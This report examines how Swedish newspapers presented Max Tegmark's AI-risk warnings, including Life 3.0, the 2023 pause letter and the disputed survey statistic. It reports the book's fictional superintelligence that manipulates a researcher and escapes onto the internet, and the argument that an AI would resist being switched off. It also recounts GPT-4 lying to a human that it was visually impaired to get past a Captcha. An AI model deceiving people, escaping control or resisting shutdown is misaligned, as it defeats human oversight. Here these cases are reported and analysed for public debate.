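# Max Tegmark in Swedish Newspapers on AI Risk, 2017 to 2025

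## Who is Max Tegmark, and what did Swedish readers first hear from him about AI?

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Swedes first knew him as a cosmologist. He grew up in Bromma, a suburb of Stockholm, and was studying at the Stockholm School of Economics when a classmate gave him a memoir by the physicist Richard Feynman. The book changed his life, according to a profile by the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA, 2019). He also earned a degree in engineering physics at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, then completed his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994 and moved to MIT ten years later. In his first popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014),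 he proposed that everything mathematics can describe also exists. The next year, KTH (2015) awarded him its Great Prize of 1.2 million kronor and compared him to Carl Sagan as a populariser of cosmology.

The last chapter of the 2014 book touched on superhuman artificial intelligence, and in the same year Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute. According to IVA, he did so because he feared that a superintelligence could threaten humanity. Leading AI researchers joined, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave ten million dollars for research on how to steer more powerful AI towards good ends. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability at practically every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a human can. Superintelligence may follow soon after AGI, since an AGI could do AI research.

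### The newspapers

Four Swedish newspapers matter most in this report. Dagens Nyheter is a Stockholm morning paper with a liberal editorial page, and Svenska Dagbladet is its more conservative local rival. Aftonbladet is a national tabloid with a social democratic editorial page. Göteborgs-Posten is a liberal paper from Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city.

In each newspaper, claims about AI can appear in different kinds of text. News reporters are supposed to keep their own views out of their articles. The culture pages carry reviews and essays, and in Sweden they also carry long debates about politics and ideas that a foreign reader might expect elsewhere in the paper. A debate article (*debattartikel*) is a signed opinion piece by an outside writer, often a professor, a politician or the head of an organisation, and an opponent can answer it with a published reply (*replik*). The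 newspaper chooses the article but does not vouch for its opinion, so a warning published under Tegmark's name in Dagens Nyheter is his view rather than the newspaper's finding.

Framing is a journalist's choice of what to put first, whom to quote and what to treat as the issue. A journalist who has spent an hour with Tegmark can open with the end of humanity, jobs in Swedish factories or his leather jacket without getting any facts wrong.

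### The argument of *Life 3.0*

Tegmark's case reached a broad public with *Life 3.0*, published in English in August 2017. The Stockholm publisher Volante released the Swedish edition, *Liv 3.0* (2017), in a 463-page translation by Helena Sjöstrand Svenn and Gösta Svenn.

It opens with a story in which a group of young researchers secretly builds a superintelligence, uses it to make money and improve the world, and ends up controlling the world economy and the world itself. In one version the machine manipulates one of the researchers, gets past every security barrier and escapes onto the internet.

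The title of *Life 3.0* comes from Tegmark's division of life into three stages. According to one reader's notes on the book, he defines life broadly as a process that can keep its complexity and replicate. Its "hardware" is the body, and its "software" is the skill and knowledge that govern what the body does. Bacteria, which appeared some four billion years ago, are Life 1.0 because evolution shaped both their hardware and their software. Humans are Life 2.0. Evolution shaped their bodies, but they write much of their own software by learning skills such as tennis or law. Life 3.0, which does not yet exist on Earth, would also design its hardware. According to the book, many AI researchers think it may arrive during the coming century, perhaps within the lifetime of people now living.

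Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, an early blog review, criticized the book's title as misleading because the book says little about redesigned hardware and its core is a future "singularity" in AI. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that shoots up in ability.) The objection seems fair, and it points to the step the book's argument most depends on. Publishers Weekly's *Life 3.0*, a trade review, singled out the same step, "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build smarter versions of themselves, faster and faster, until they surpass human intellects.

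Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and he treats that ability as a matter of physics. He told The Guardian, in an interview that MIT News excerpted, that intelligence is a kind of information processing carried out by elementary particles as they move, and that "there's no law of physics" against building machines more intelligent than people. Brains process information with carbon compounds, and silicon might do it too. This argument counters the objection that thought needs biology, but it does not settle when or whether anyone will build such a machine. Tegmark also believes that machines could be conscious, but the argument about danger does not depend on that, because a system could be dangerous with only goals and the ability to reach them.

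The danger, in Tegmark's account, comes from competence combined with the wrong goals, not from hatred. He gives the example of an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric dam who bears ants no ill will but floods an anthill because it lies where the water has to go. A superintelligence whose goals left out human welfare could treat people the same way.

At a seminar in the European Parliament in October 2017, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that nobody would give a machine bad goals, and asked why anyone would be foolish enough to program a machine to preserve itself at all costs. Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg who has written about AI risk for years, was on the same panel. He replied that choosing safe goals is extremely difficult, and that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any goal is likely to protect itself without being programmed to, since it can't achieve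 anything once it is switched off. Häggström's account of the exchange is on the same blog as *On Tegmark's Life 3.0* (2017), his review of Tegmark's book.

Tegmark divides the problem into three parts. Machines must learn to understand human goals, adopt them and keep them. A machine could understand what people want but pursue something else, and one that rewrites its own software might lose a goal it once had.

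In *Sverige kan bli föregångsland inom tillämpning av AI* ("Sweden can become a leading country in applying AI"), an interview with the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Tegmark also told Swedish readers how people have learned from mistakes. They discovered fire, suffered fires and invented the extinguisher. They built cars, crashed them and invented the seat belt. But with nuclear weapons and superintelligent AI, he said, humanity has to get it right the first time, because there may be no second chance. The comparison with nuclear weapons is only as convincing as the earlier step in his argument, that AI would rapidly improve itself. If AI were to improve slowly and fail in small ways first, people could keep correcting it as they corrected cars.

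The book does not predict how things will end. It lays out twelve futures:

- In a "libertarian utopia" and an "egalitarian utopia" people prosper in freedom.
- A "benevolent dictator" AI looks after people and restricts their liberty, while a "protector god" interferes sparingly and lets them run their own affairs.
- A "gatekeeper" AI has the task of preventing any more dangerous AI. An "enslaved god" works in confinement for its human masters.
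- "Conquerors" get rid of humanity, "zookeepers" keep a few people alive, and "descendants" replace humans as a kind of children.
- The remaining scenarios are a surveillance state named after Orwell's *1984*, a return to pre-industrial life, and self-destruction.

Humans die out in three of the twelve. Tegmark endorses none of them and asks his readers which future they would want.

### How Sweden received *Liv 3.0*

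The evidence on the Swedish reception from 2017 to 2022 comes from a blog, a publisher's blurb, a company's interview and an academy's magazine, not from the four newspapers. Dagens Nyheter and Svenska Dagbladet keep many articles behind paywalls, and this evidence doesn't show whether the papers' critics reviewed the book or how they judged it. The wider subject was in the news. In October 2017 Häggström noted on his blog that Dagens Nyheter and two Swedish public radio channels had covered a visiting researchers' programme on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg.

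Häggström's review appeared two weeks later. He had read the Swedish edition, a birthday present from its translators, and found it good, pleasant and easy to read, but less new than he had hoped. Much of it covered the same ground as *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, though it had more on cosmology and consciousness and was far less demanding.

Häggström's one substantial disagreement was about timing. Tegmark reports that "virtually nobody" expects superhuman AI within the next few years. Häggström had said the same, but he had begun to wonder what the evidence was. Experts usually answered that they did not know how to build AGI, that progress was hard work and that present systems were stupid in many ways. Following an essay by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that all of this could still be true a year before the breakthrough. He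 also noticed that Tegmark, as far as he could remember, only reports the consensus and never says that he shares it. Perhaps Tegmark had seen how weak the evidence was and preferred not to draw attention to it, Häggström reasoned, since a writer on a strange subject may want to sound sober and panic would help nobody. Häggström presented this as a guess, but he was on Tegmark's side of the argument, and his guess suggests that the calm tone of 2017 may have been partly a choice.

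The publisher also took a calm tone. In the Swedish blurb, reproduced on the book site BookWyrm, it promises a "rational middle way" that rejects both technology scepticism and digital utopia. The people praising the book on the same page include Musk, a donor to the institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has sat on its board, so their praise is not independent. A Swedish reader on the site was less enthusiastic and would have preferred three books with a tighter focus to one sprawling one.

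Others repeated some of the publicity. The blurb calls *Liv 3.0* a future standard work on humanity's future existence, and an undated BCG interview, which calls the book recent, describes it in almost the same words. BCG sells advice to companies, many of them eager to use AI, and it published the interview itself under a headline that suits that business. The interview begins with Tegmark's near "rock star" status, the overfull lecture halls and the selfies. It mentions that people have called him the world's smartest Swede, a title he dismisses as the sort of thing journalists like.

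The interview is less flattering to industry than its opening. Tegmark says that AI benefits the factory owner while the factory worker loses a job, and that politicians therefore have to pass laws that share out the gains. He argues that Sweden showed other countries the way with its welfare state and could do so again with peaceful uses of AI, in health care for example. He worries that China and the United States are spending heavily on making AI more powerful while work on controlling it lags behind. He recommends the Apollo programme as a model, because its leaders thought through everything that could go wrong before they launched. BCG also made a pull quote of the warning about getting it right the first time. But the piece presents a celebrity and a national opportunity before it gets to the danger.

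The profile in the magazine of IVA, the engineering academy, is much the same. Its headline is about the "superstar" who wants AI that people can trust. IVA was giving Tegmark its gold medal for 2019, alongside the founders of Spotify, and the citation praised his courage in taking on existential questions and mentioned both the "opportunities and risks" of AI. The profile dwells on his black leather jacket and sold-out lectures. It reports that demand for him after *Liv 3.0* was so great that his publisher once had him appear on a Swedish stage as a live hologram.

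It also preserves a sterner warning from August 2018, when Tegmark hosted an episode of *Sommar*, a public radio series in which an invited guest speaks for about 90 minutes, with music. He told listeners that, as a technology nerd, he knew how easy it is to fall in love with technology and leave the responsibility for its use to someone else. As with nuclear weapons, he said, a single mistake would be enough, and then it would be too late. In 2020, when he was already famous well beyond readers of the science pages, the association Swedes Worldwide named him International Swede of the Year. Surf Wiki's *International Swede of the Year* also lists the footballer Pia Sundhage and the singer Zara Larsson as recipients.

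Tegmark insisted throughout these years that he was an optimist, though a conditional one. In Massive Science's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, he said that one can be optimistic that the sun will rise whatever anyone does, but not about passing an exam one has not studied for. In December 2017 he pointed out to the Michael Dukakis Institute, an American organisation, that he had not called his book "Doom and Gloom 3.0". IVA closed its profile with the advice from *Liv 3.0* to become a "conscious optimist" and to start from the society one wants, not only from the society one fears.

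Neither Swedish interview includes a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and Tegmark does not ask anyone in them to stop building more powerful AI. He wanted safety research to speed up and catch up. This was a milder request than the one in the institute's pause letter of March 2023, which called for a halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems.

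## How did Swedish media present Tegmark and his warnings in 2023?

### A promised grant

Tegmark made news in Sweden in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Expo, a magazine that investigates the far right, reported that the Future of Life Institute had promised $100,000 to a foundation whose board consisted of editors of Nya Dagbladet, a website that Expo calls pro-Nazi. Tegmark had signed the letter of intent, which became a public document when the foundation sent it to the county authorities in Dalarna while trying to register.

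In mid-December, Tegmark answered Expo's first questions by saying that the information was wrong and that the institute had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". He stopped answering after Expo showed him the letter.

On 18 January, the Future of Life Institute explained in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) that in August 2022 it had declared its intention to fund the foundation. It rejected the proposal in November, after further checks showed that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. The institute said it had paid nothing and admitted that its initial vetting was insufficient. If that chronology is right, Tegmark's denial was literally accurate when he wrote it, but it left out the promise he had signed.

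Five outlets, including Aftonbladet and the University of Gothenburg's magazine, wrote about the pause letter or Tegmark's views on AI later that year without mentioning the affair.

### The pause letter

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a far more capable model, in mid-March 2023. Häggström, who had reviewed *Liv 3.0* in 2017, wrote about this period in *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (Fri Tanke, 2023) ("Developments 2021–2023"), the afterword to a new edition of his own book on AI. He dates a new era to the release of ChatGPT and writes that recurring headlines turned a concern for experts into something people argued about in schools and workplaces. Fears extended beyond human extinction. Häggström cites an article in Dagens Nyheter in which the chair of the Swedish Writers' Union worried that AI "could wipe us out", referring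 to authors.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and governments should impose it if the companies could not agree on one quickly. Other AI research could continue.

The signatories gave two main reasons. First, they said the companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. Second, they argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, automate every job, or develop minds that might one day replace people. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the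 risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the stronger the grounds for that confidence had to be. This would put the burden of proof on developers, rather than requiring critics to show that a system is dangerous before it is held back.

OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories agreed and said that point had come.

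During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. Politicians would meanwhile speed up work on new regulators, on tracking large concentrations of computing power and on liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, clarified parts of the letter. "More powerful than GPT-4" could mean any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It conceded that this was also too short to finish the work, but said a pause could help build the political will for it. The institute cited as a precedent the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California,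 in 1975.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and, from Sweden, Häggström and Yngve Sundblad, an emeritus professor at KTH.

### Aftonbladet finds its expert

Aftonbladet reported the letter on 30 March. The day before, the American magazine Time had named the most famous signatory in its headline, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023). Aftonbladet's reporter, Joachim Kerpner, featured Häggström instead and did not mention Musk or Tegmark. The quotations from Kerpner's article, *The expert's alarm* (2023), come from an English translation that a blogger posted the day it appeared.

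The article opens with the demand for a six-month break, followed by Häggström's fear that people will create an AI "that destroys us". A photo caption in the original Swedish has the verb *förintar*, "annihilates". In the interview that makes up the rest of the article, Häggström explains that companies release products before they are safe because each wants to dominate the market first. He thinks people can perhaps live with the risk for now, but that it grows as the systems become more powerful. He also describes the "black box" problem, which is that the developers themselves do not understand what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program GPT-4 runs on.

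Kerpner asked how good AI could be, and Häggström answered that it might solve the great problems of society, climate and natural resources if people stopped rushing. When Kerpner asked what it would take to remove the danger, Häggström called that very difficult and said that AI researchers could not really answer it either. This reply is awkward because he had signed the letter, which asked for rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and a six-month pause is a short time for researchers to work out how to do that.

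The headline in Aftonbladet was that AI has "started to manipulate us". The claim rests on a test described in an OpenAI report, in which GPT-4 needed to get past a Captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. GPT-4 asked a human for help and, when the human asked whether it was a robot, answered that it was visually impaired. The institute's FAQ also cites the case, but more carefully, as an example of what GPT-4 "could be prompted into" doing. The test is evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone, but it doesn't show that AI had begun to manipulate Aftonbladet's readers.

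Nobody in the article disagrees with Häggström, and the article makes him, rather than Tegmark, the main Swedish advocate of a letter from Tegmark's own institute. This was one newspaper's coverage on one day, so it doesn't show how Dagens Nyheter or Svenska Dagbladet handled the letter.

Kerpner reported 1,382 signatures. The institute counted 27,565 on 5 May, and the total had reached 33,002 by mid-August. Because anyone could sign online, the later totals reflect the letter's fame more than expert opinion. The institute acknowledged that people had maliciously added false names before the official launch, and said it had since verified the prominent ones.

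### The replies

In April, Aftonbladet published a reply to Häggström by Mathias Sundin, a technology enthusiast and former member of parliament. Sundin wrote that GPT-4 can't think and is not intelligent, "not even a little". Häggström quotes the line in the Fri Tanke afterword as typical of a common argument that there is nothing to worry about if the intelligence is fake.

Häggström answers with a puzzle that researchers gave to PaLM, a Google language model, in 2022. A man stands in a world-famous French museum in front of its best-known painting, and the artist reminds him of his favourite childhood cartoon character. PaLM had to name the country that the object in the character's hand comes from. It went from the Louvre to the *Mona Lisa*, to Leonardo da Vinci, to the Ninja Turtle Leonardo, to his sword, a katana, and then to Japan. Häggström argues that anyone who would call this reasoning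 in a person has to call it reasoning in a machine. That seems enough to refute "not even a little", though it doesn't show how far such systems will develop.

Moa Johansson, an associate professor of data science and AI in Gothenburg, made a more careful objection. She co-wrote an opinion piece in Göteborgs-Posten that accused Häggström of scaremongering, according to *AI*, an article in the University of Gothenburg's magazine, GU Journal. She told the magazine that ChatGPT was impressive but nowhere near general intelligence, and that making a neural network larger does not guarantee that it will become superintelligent. She wanted more attention given to immediate problems such as false information.

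Häggström told the magazine that AGI might be 20 or 30 years away but would most likely come within a decade, perhaps even the next year. He and Johansson disagree about the odds, but her point about guarantees doesn't refute his. A warning about risk is justified if the chance of disaster is substantial, so she would have to show that the chance is small.

Unlike Aftonbladet's first report, GU Journal included a critic with relevant expertise alongside the man giving the warning. Tegmark appears in the article mainly as the source of a disputed claim about how many AI researchers fear extinction. Both Häggström and Johansson told the magazine that they had never spoken to so many journalists.

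### What the letter was for

No laboratory paused, and in August Konrad Olsson, a columnist at the magazine Scandinavian Mind, wrote that the letter had met "mostly ridicule in the media or, at best, a friendly shrug". He also had the impression that nobody had really expected a halt. *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate* (Olsson, 2023) gives no examples of this media reaction, and Aftonbladet's report neither ridiculed the letter nor shrugged it off.

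He was largely right about that, and Tegmark agreed. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause", Tegmark told the news site Semafor in September. In the interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he described a great deal of pent-up anxiety among people who kept quiet for fear of being called "Luddite scaremongers". His main goal was to make the worry legitimate, so that people would feel safe asking whether some things needed to slow down. He was delighted with the progress towards that goal, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and to politicians who now felt comfortable raising the subject. He made the same case to The Guardian, as The Decoder reported in *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* (2023).

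In September, Häggström wrote that the proposal for a pause had been something of a red herring, since most signatories realised that it was neither realistic nor sufficient. He had said much the same before the demand failed. At the end of March, within days of signing, he told GU Journal that a pause was "not enough" and that the aim was to draw attention and persuade the right people to stop, so that the law could catch up.

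Häggström's own history also supports Tegmark's remark about Luddites. In the 2021 first edition of his book, he dismissed an emergency brake on AI as completely unrealistic. When he raised the idea in an online lecture in December 2022, he was nervous about looking like a backward neo-Luddite, and he relaxed only when another researcher published a long essay in favour of slowing down. Häggström had warned about AI for years, so if he felt that pressure, others probably did too. That pressure also fits his 2017 guess that Tegmark's calm in *Life 3.0* was partly tactical.

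In March, the institute had seemed to mean the demand more literally. Its FAQ said the "central hope" was that the companies racing to develop AI would stop and coordinate. The institute may have hoped for this without expecting it, but readers of a news report see only the demand. Aftonbladet told its readers that researchers wanted a six-month break, which some of those researchers saw mainly as a way to get press coverage of the subject.

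In the longer run, Tegmark wanted compulsory safety standards. He compared them to the rules for medicines, which a company can't sell until it has convinced the US Food and Drug Administration that the benefits outweigh the risks. Agreeing on standards would itself cause the pause, because companies that could not meet them would have to wait.

Albergotti pointed out that regulators test a drug after someone has made it, which could be too late with a sufficiently dangerous AI. Tegmark replied that governments already regulate research on dangerous viruses inside the laboratory. When Albergotti objected that there had still been a laboratory leak and that many people had died, Tegmark answered that this called for even stronger rules. That answer is weak by his own standards, because he had told Swedish radio listeners in 2018 that a single mistake with superintelligence would be enough,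 and so containment that sometimes fails would offer little protection. He and the researcher Steve Omohundro had recently made a proposal that addresses the problem more directly. They proposed building AI so that mathematical proof can establish in advance that its critical behaviour stays within set limits, though they acknowledged that the technical obstacles remained.

### *Sommar*, 1 August 2023

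Talk of extinction became more respectable between the letter and Tegmark's next big Swedish appearance. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

On 1 August Tegmark hosted *Sommar* again. Less than two minutes in, he told listeners that he believed the AI people are trying to build will "probably" (*antagligen*) annihilate all of humanity "pretty soon". He had described the consequences of a mistake with AI in the same series five years earlier, but he now thought such a mistake more likely than not.

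The rest of the talk is less bleak. Häggström (2024), in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, quotes several passages in Swedish, with timestamps and his own English translations. At 2:05, half a minute after the grim prediction, Tegmark asks what people can do today to steer towards a more hopeful future. At 3:48 he compares extinction through AI to a child riding a bicycle over a precipice despite many warnings. He says extinction would be tragic and unnecessary, because humanity is young in cosmic terms and its future can be much better than its past if it avoids the precipice.

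Nearly 55 minutes in, Tegmark turns to what happens if people do change course. He says the superintelligence must be under human control, nobody may use it maliciously, and its goals must not be wrong or compete with those of humans. If those conditions are met, he says, it would be like Christmas for anyone who loves research, because only the laws of physics would limit what it could discover. He believes it would quickly find cures for all diseases, lift everyone out of poverty and stabilise the climate. At 56:10 he explains that he wants to preserve these possibilities as well as avoid problems. At 1:04:00 he says that humans don't need to compete with AI, and that it is only "Moloch" trying to fool them into thinking they do. Moloch is a nickname in AI circles for competitive pressure that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants.

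Two weeks later, Olsson's column mentioned the talk in passing as part of Tegmark's return to public attention. It contrasted him with Marc Andreessen, an American investor who had published an essay on why AI is nothing to fear. Olsson admired the opening story of *Life 3.0*, but he had come to think that Tegmark's and Nick Bostrom's ideas were "fiction, not fact", at least if one believed Andreessen. The column described current AI as autocorrect on steroids, with no hidden consciousness. Olsson felt that Andreessen was winning, but admitted that this might be his own bias as an optimist.

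The objection about consciousness doesn't apply to Tegmark's argument, which does not depend on consciousness. Häggström answers the rest in his afterword. Andreessen argues that an AI is mathematics and computer code and therefore will not develop a mind of its own or a wish to kill anyone. Häggström replies that this assumes nothing built from simple, unintelligent parts can be intelligent, which would mean that a human brain couldn't be intelligent either.

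In March 2024, Sundin, by then a member of the Swedish government's AI commission, started a quarrel with Häggström by writing about Tegmark in the Australian online magazine Quillette. *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* carries a photograph of Tegmark on a dark stage, under a line to the effect that imagining a disaster doesn't make it happen. Sundin quoted the prediction from the start of the *Sommar* talk. Häggström reproduces the passage and accepts the translation, but objects to Sundin's comment that there were "no ifs or buts" and no "10 percent risk", just "the promise of certain doom". Neither this quarrel nor Olsson's column shows how the newspapers' own radio critics received the talk.

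The Swedish quotations largely show that Tegmark did not present doom as certain. Sundin's own translation includes the word "probably". Tegmark also speaks conditionally at 3:48, where the future depends on avoiding the precipice, and at 54:45, where he begins a long account of the good outcome by asking what happens if people change course. He calls himself an activist, and he would have nothing to campaign for if he thought doom was certain.

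Sundin's point about the ten percent is stronger. None of the quoted passages includes a figure, and "probably" implies a risk far higher than one in ten. Häggström shows only that Tegmark thinks a good future is possible, and the opening of the talk suggests that Tegmark thinks it unlikely. Someone who switched off after two minutes would have heard a respected physicist predict the end of humanity and missed the hope he expressed later.

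Häggström goes further and accuses Sundin of lying, expecting that Quillette's readers would know no Swedish and couldn't check. Häggström was not neutral, since he had signed the pause letter, shares Tegmark's position, and had already written one newspaper article and two blog posts against Sundin in 2023. His quotations prove that Sundin's summary was wrong, but not that Sundin knew it was.

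## Do half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk of extinction?

Sundin attacked Tegmark in Quillette in 2024, but he had already criticized a single statistic in the spring of 2023. A journalist at Dagens Nyheter criticized it too.

### The asteroid essay

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked readers of Time to imagine that a large asteroid was heading for Earth and that half of all astronomers gave it at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He wrote that we would expect humanity to start work on deflecting it. According to a recent survey, he continued, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, yet the main responses had been denial, mockery and resignation. Later in the article he repeated the figure, this time for "half of all AI researchers". Both times he linked to a 2022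 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California.

The essay uses the figure to present one physicist's alarm as the judgement of a profession. This is in tension with Tegmark's claim that "superintelligence denial" is common among AI experts because their funding and cognitive biases keep them from seeing the danger. He could answer that a warning counts for more when it comes from people inclined to deny the danger. But the comparison with astronomers is generous, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from measurements and nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI.

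The essay appeared on 25 April. Two weeks later, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin (2023) called the claim a factoid, something people believe because they keep hearing it. He criticized not only Tegmark but also the American technology critic Tristan Harris, who had made the figure the main argument of a popular talk, and Harari, who had attributed it to "over 700 top academics". Sundin's main objection was that the question had a response rate of 4 percent.

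In Dagens Nyheter that spring, the science journalist Maria Gunther called Tegmark's claim "made-up facts" that damaged his credibility. In his reply, Tegmark addressed the sample size, the students among the respondents and who had chosen to answer. He also objected that the newspaper's own headline was overstated. The English wording of Gunther's charge comes from Sundin's site, Warp News, which published both sides in translation and was a party to the dispute.

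### What the survey asked

AI Impacts emailed its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 of them (17 percent) answered at least part of it.

Respondents to the disputed question estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 percent. Sundin counted 162 answers, 81 of them at 10 percent or higher, so "half" is exactly right for the people who answered.

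The word "extinction" is less exact. The survey question also covered machines permanently taking power from humans but leaving them alive, so a respondent who feared only that could also have answered 10 percent. Tegmark left that part out. In *FAQ*, her defence of the surveys she leads, Grace (2025) concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other catastrophes, and she warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

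Sundin also accused Tegmark and the others of picking the more frightening of two similar questions. The other question covered the same outcome from "future AI advances" in general, and the median of its 149 answers was only 5 percent. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the broader risk can't be smaller than the narrower one. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be noise, because different people answered the two questions, or that a specific scenario may feel more likely than a general one.

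So Sundin was right that the choice of question mattered. But the survey had a third question, about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 people who answered, 48 percent gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and a quarter gave it zero. Sundin discussed this question at length and pointed out that the median respondent gave an extremely good outcome twice the probability of an extremely bad one, but he left out the 48 percent. That figure is the best support for Tegmark's claim in the survey. Optimism about the most likely outcome doesn't contradict it, since a person can expect AI to turn out well and still see a 10 percent chance of disaster.

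### Where the 4 percent comes from

Sundin divided 162 answers by 4,271 invitations and got 3.8 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the result isn't a response rate in the usual sense, because most respondents never saw the question. To keep the survey short, the software showed many questions only to a random part of the respondents. If all 4,271 researchers had taken part and the software had shown this question to a quarter of them, Sundin's method would have given a response rate of 25 percent, even though nobody had refused to answer.

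In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that more than 90 percent of those who saw a question answered it, so the software showed the disputed question to no more than about 180 people. The relevant participation rate is therefore 17 percent, which is low but ordinary for a survey of busy specialists.

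A remaining weakness is that 202 of the 738 respondents in 2022 did not finish the survey. If people left because talk of catastrophe annoyed them, those who stayed would be more worried than the group that started. Grace dismisses this concern with figures from 2023, when 95 percent finished. Only 73 percent finished in 2022, so her answer doesn't fully cover the survey Tegmark cited.

### Two kinds of error

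The sample of 162 answers is large enough to support Tegmark's claim of about half, as far as sampling error is concerned. Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and the group it comes from. For a result near 50 percent, one standard error is 50 divided by the square root of the number of answers, which is about 3.9 percentage points for 162 answers. The usual 95 percent margin is roughly twice as wide, 7.7 points, and gives a range from 42 to 58 percent. A sample of this size is therefore too small to distinguish 48 percent from 52, but large enough to distinguish half from a tenth.

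Neither number measures non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. The margin of error assumes that chance alone determined who answered, but here the researchers chose whether to answer. If 17 percent took part and half of those agreed, then at least 8.5 percent of all the people contacted held the view. The other 83 percent gave no answer, so the true share could be anywhere from 8.5 percent, if none of them agreed, to 91.5 percent, if all of them did.

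Those are the limits of what is possible, and nobody thinks the extremes are likely. For the true share to be 30 percent, about 26 percent of the researchers who did not respond would have to hold the view, compared with 50 percent of those who did. That difference would be large but not absurd, and in 2023 nobody could rule it out. When someone asked about self-selection, Stein-Perlman (2022), who had worked on the analysis, replied in *2022 AI expert survey results* that he did not think the team had data on it and could not think of a good way to measure it.

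The complaint about students is weaker. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count of 81 people and added that some of them were undergraduates and graduate students. However, all of them had published at a leading conference, and seniority made little difference when Grace and colleagues checked it in their next survey. In that survey, 58 percent of all participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The share was 56 percent among those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 percent among those with 20 years or more in their field. These figures support Tegmark, though he did not have them in the spring of 2023.

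"Made-up facts" was therefore too harsh. The survey did ask the question, and half of those who answered it gave 10 percent or more. But Gunther had grounds for criticism, since Tegmark had presented the answers of a self-selected group as the opinion of a whole profession and had made the outcome sound more definite than the question did. Tegmark could have written that about half the respondents in a survey with a 17 percent response rate saw at least a 10 percent risk of extinction or something comparable, which would still have been alarming.

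His complaint about the headline is also reasonable. If a survey is too weak to show that half of AI researchers hold a view, it is too weak to show that they don't, so Sundin's headline was wrong to answer with a flat "No". The article itself reaches a more sensible conclusion, that the survey is one data point among many and people should neither ignore it nor build a case on it.

### The survey of 2,778 researchers

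AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, this time recruiting from six publication venues instead of two and paying each participant $50. Of the researchers it reached, 2,778 responded, or 15 percent. The table shows the share of respondents who put the risk at 10 percent or higher, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Outcome in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 48% (559) | 38% (2,704) |
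| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | median 5%, share not given (149) | 47% (1,321) |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 50% (162) | 51% (661) |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 41% (655) |

Tegmark's figure of half held for the question he had used, but the shares on the other questions were lower. A fair summary would be "between two fifths and a half of respondents." The larger sample cut the 95 percent margin of error on the control question to about 3.8 points, but it did not reduce the possible error from nonresponse. Since 15 percent of those contacted took part and 51 percent of them agreed, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 8 to 93 percent, a slightly wider range than before.

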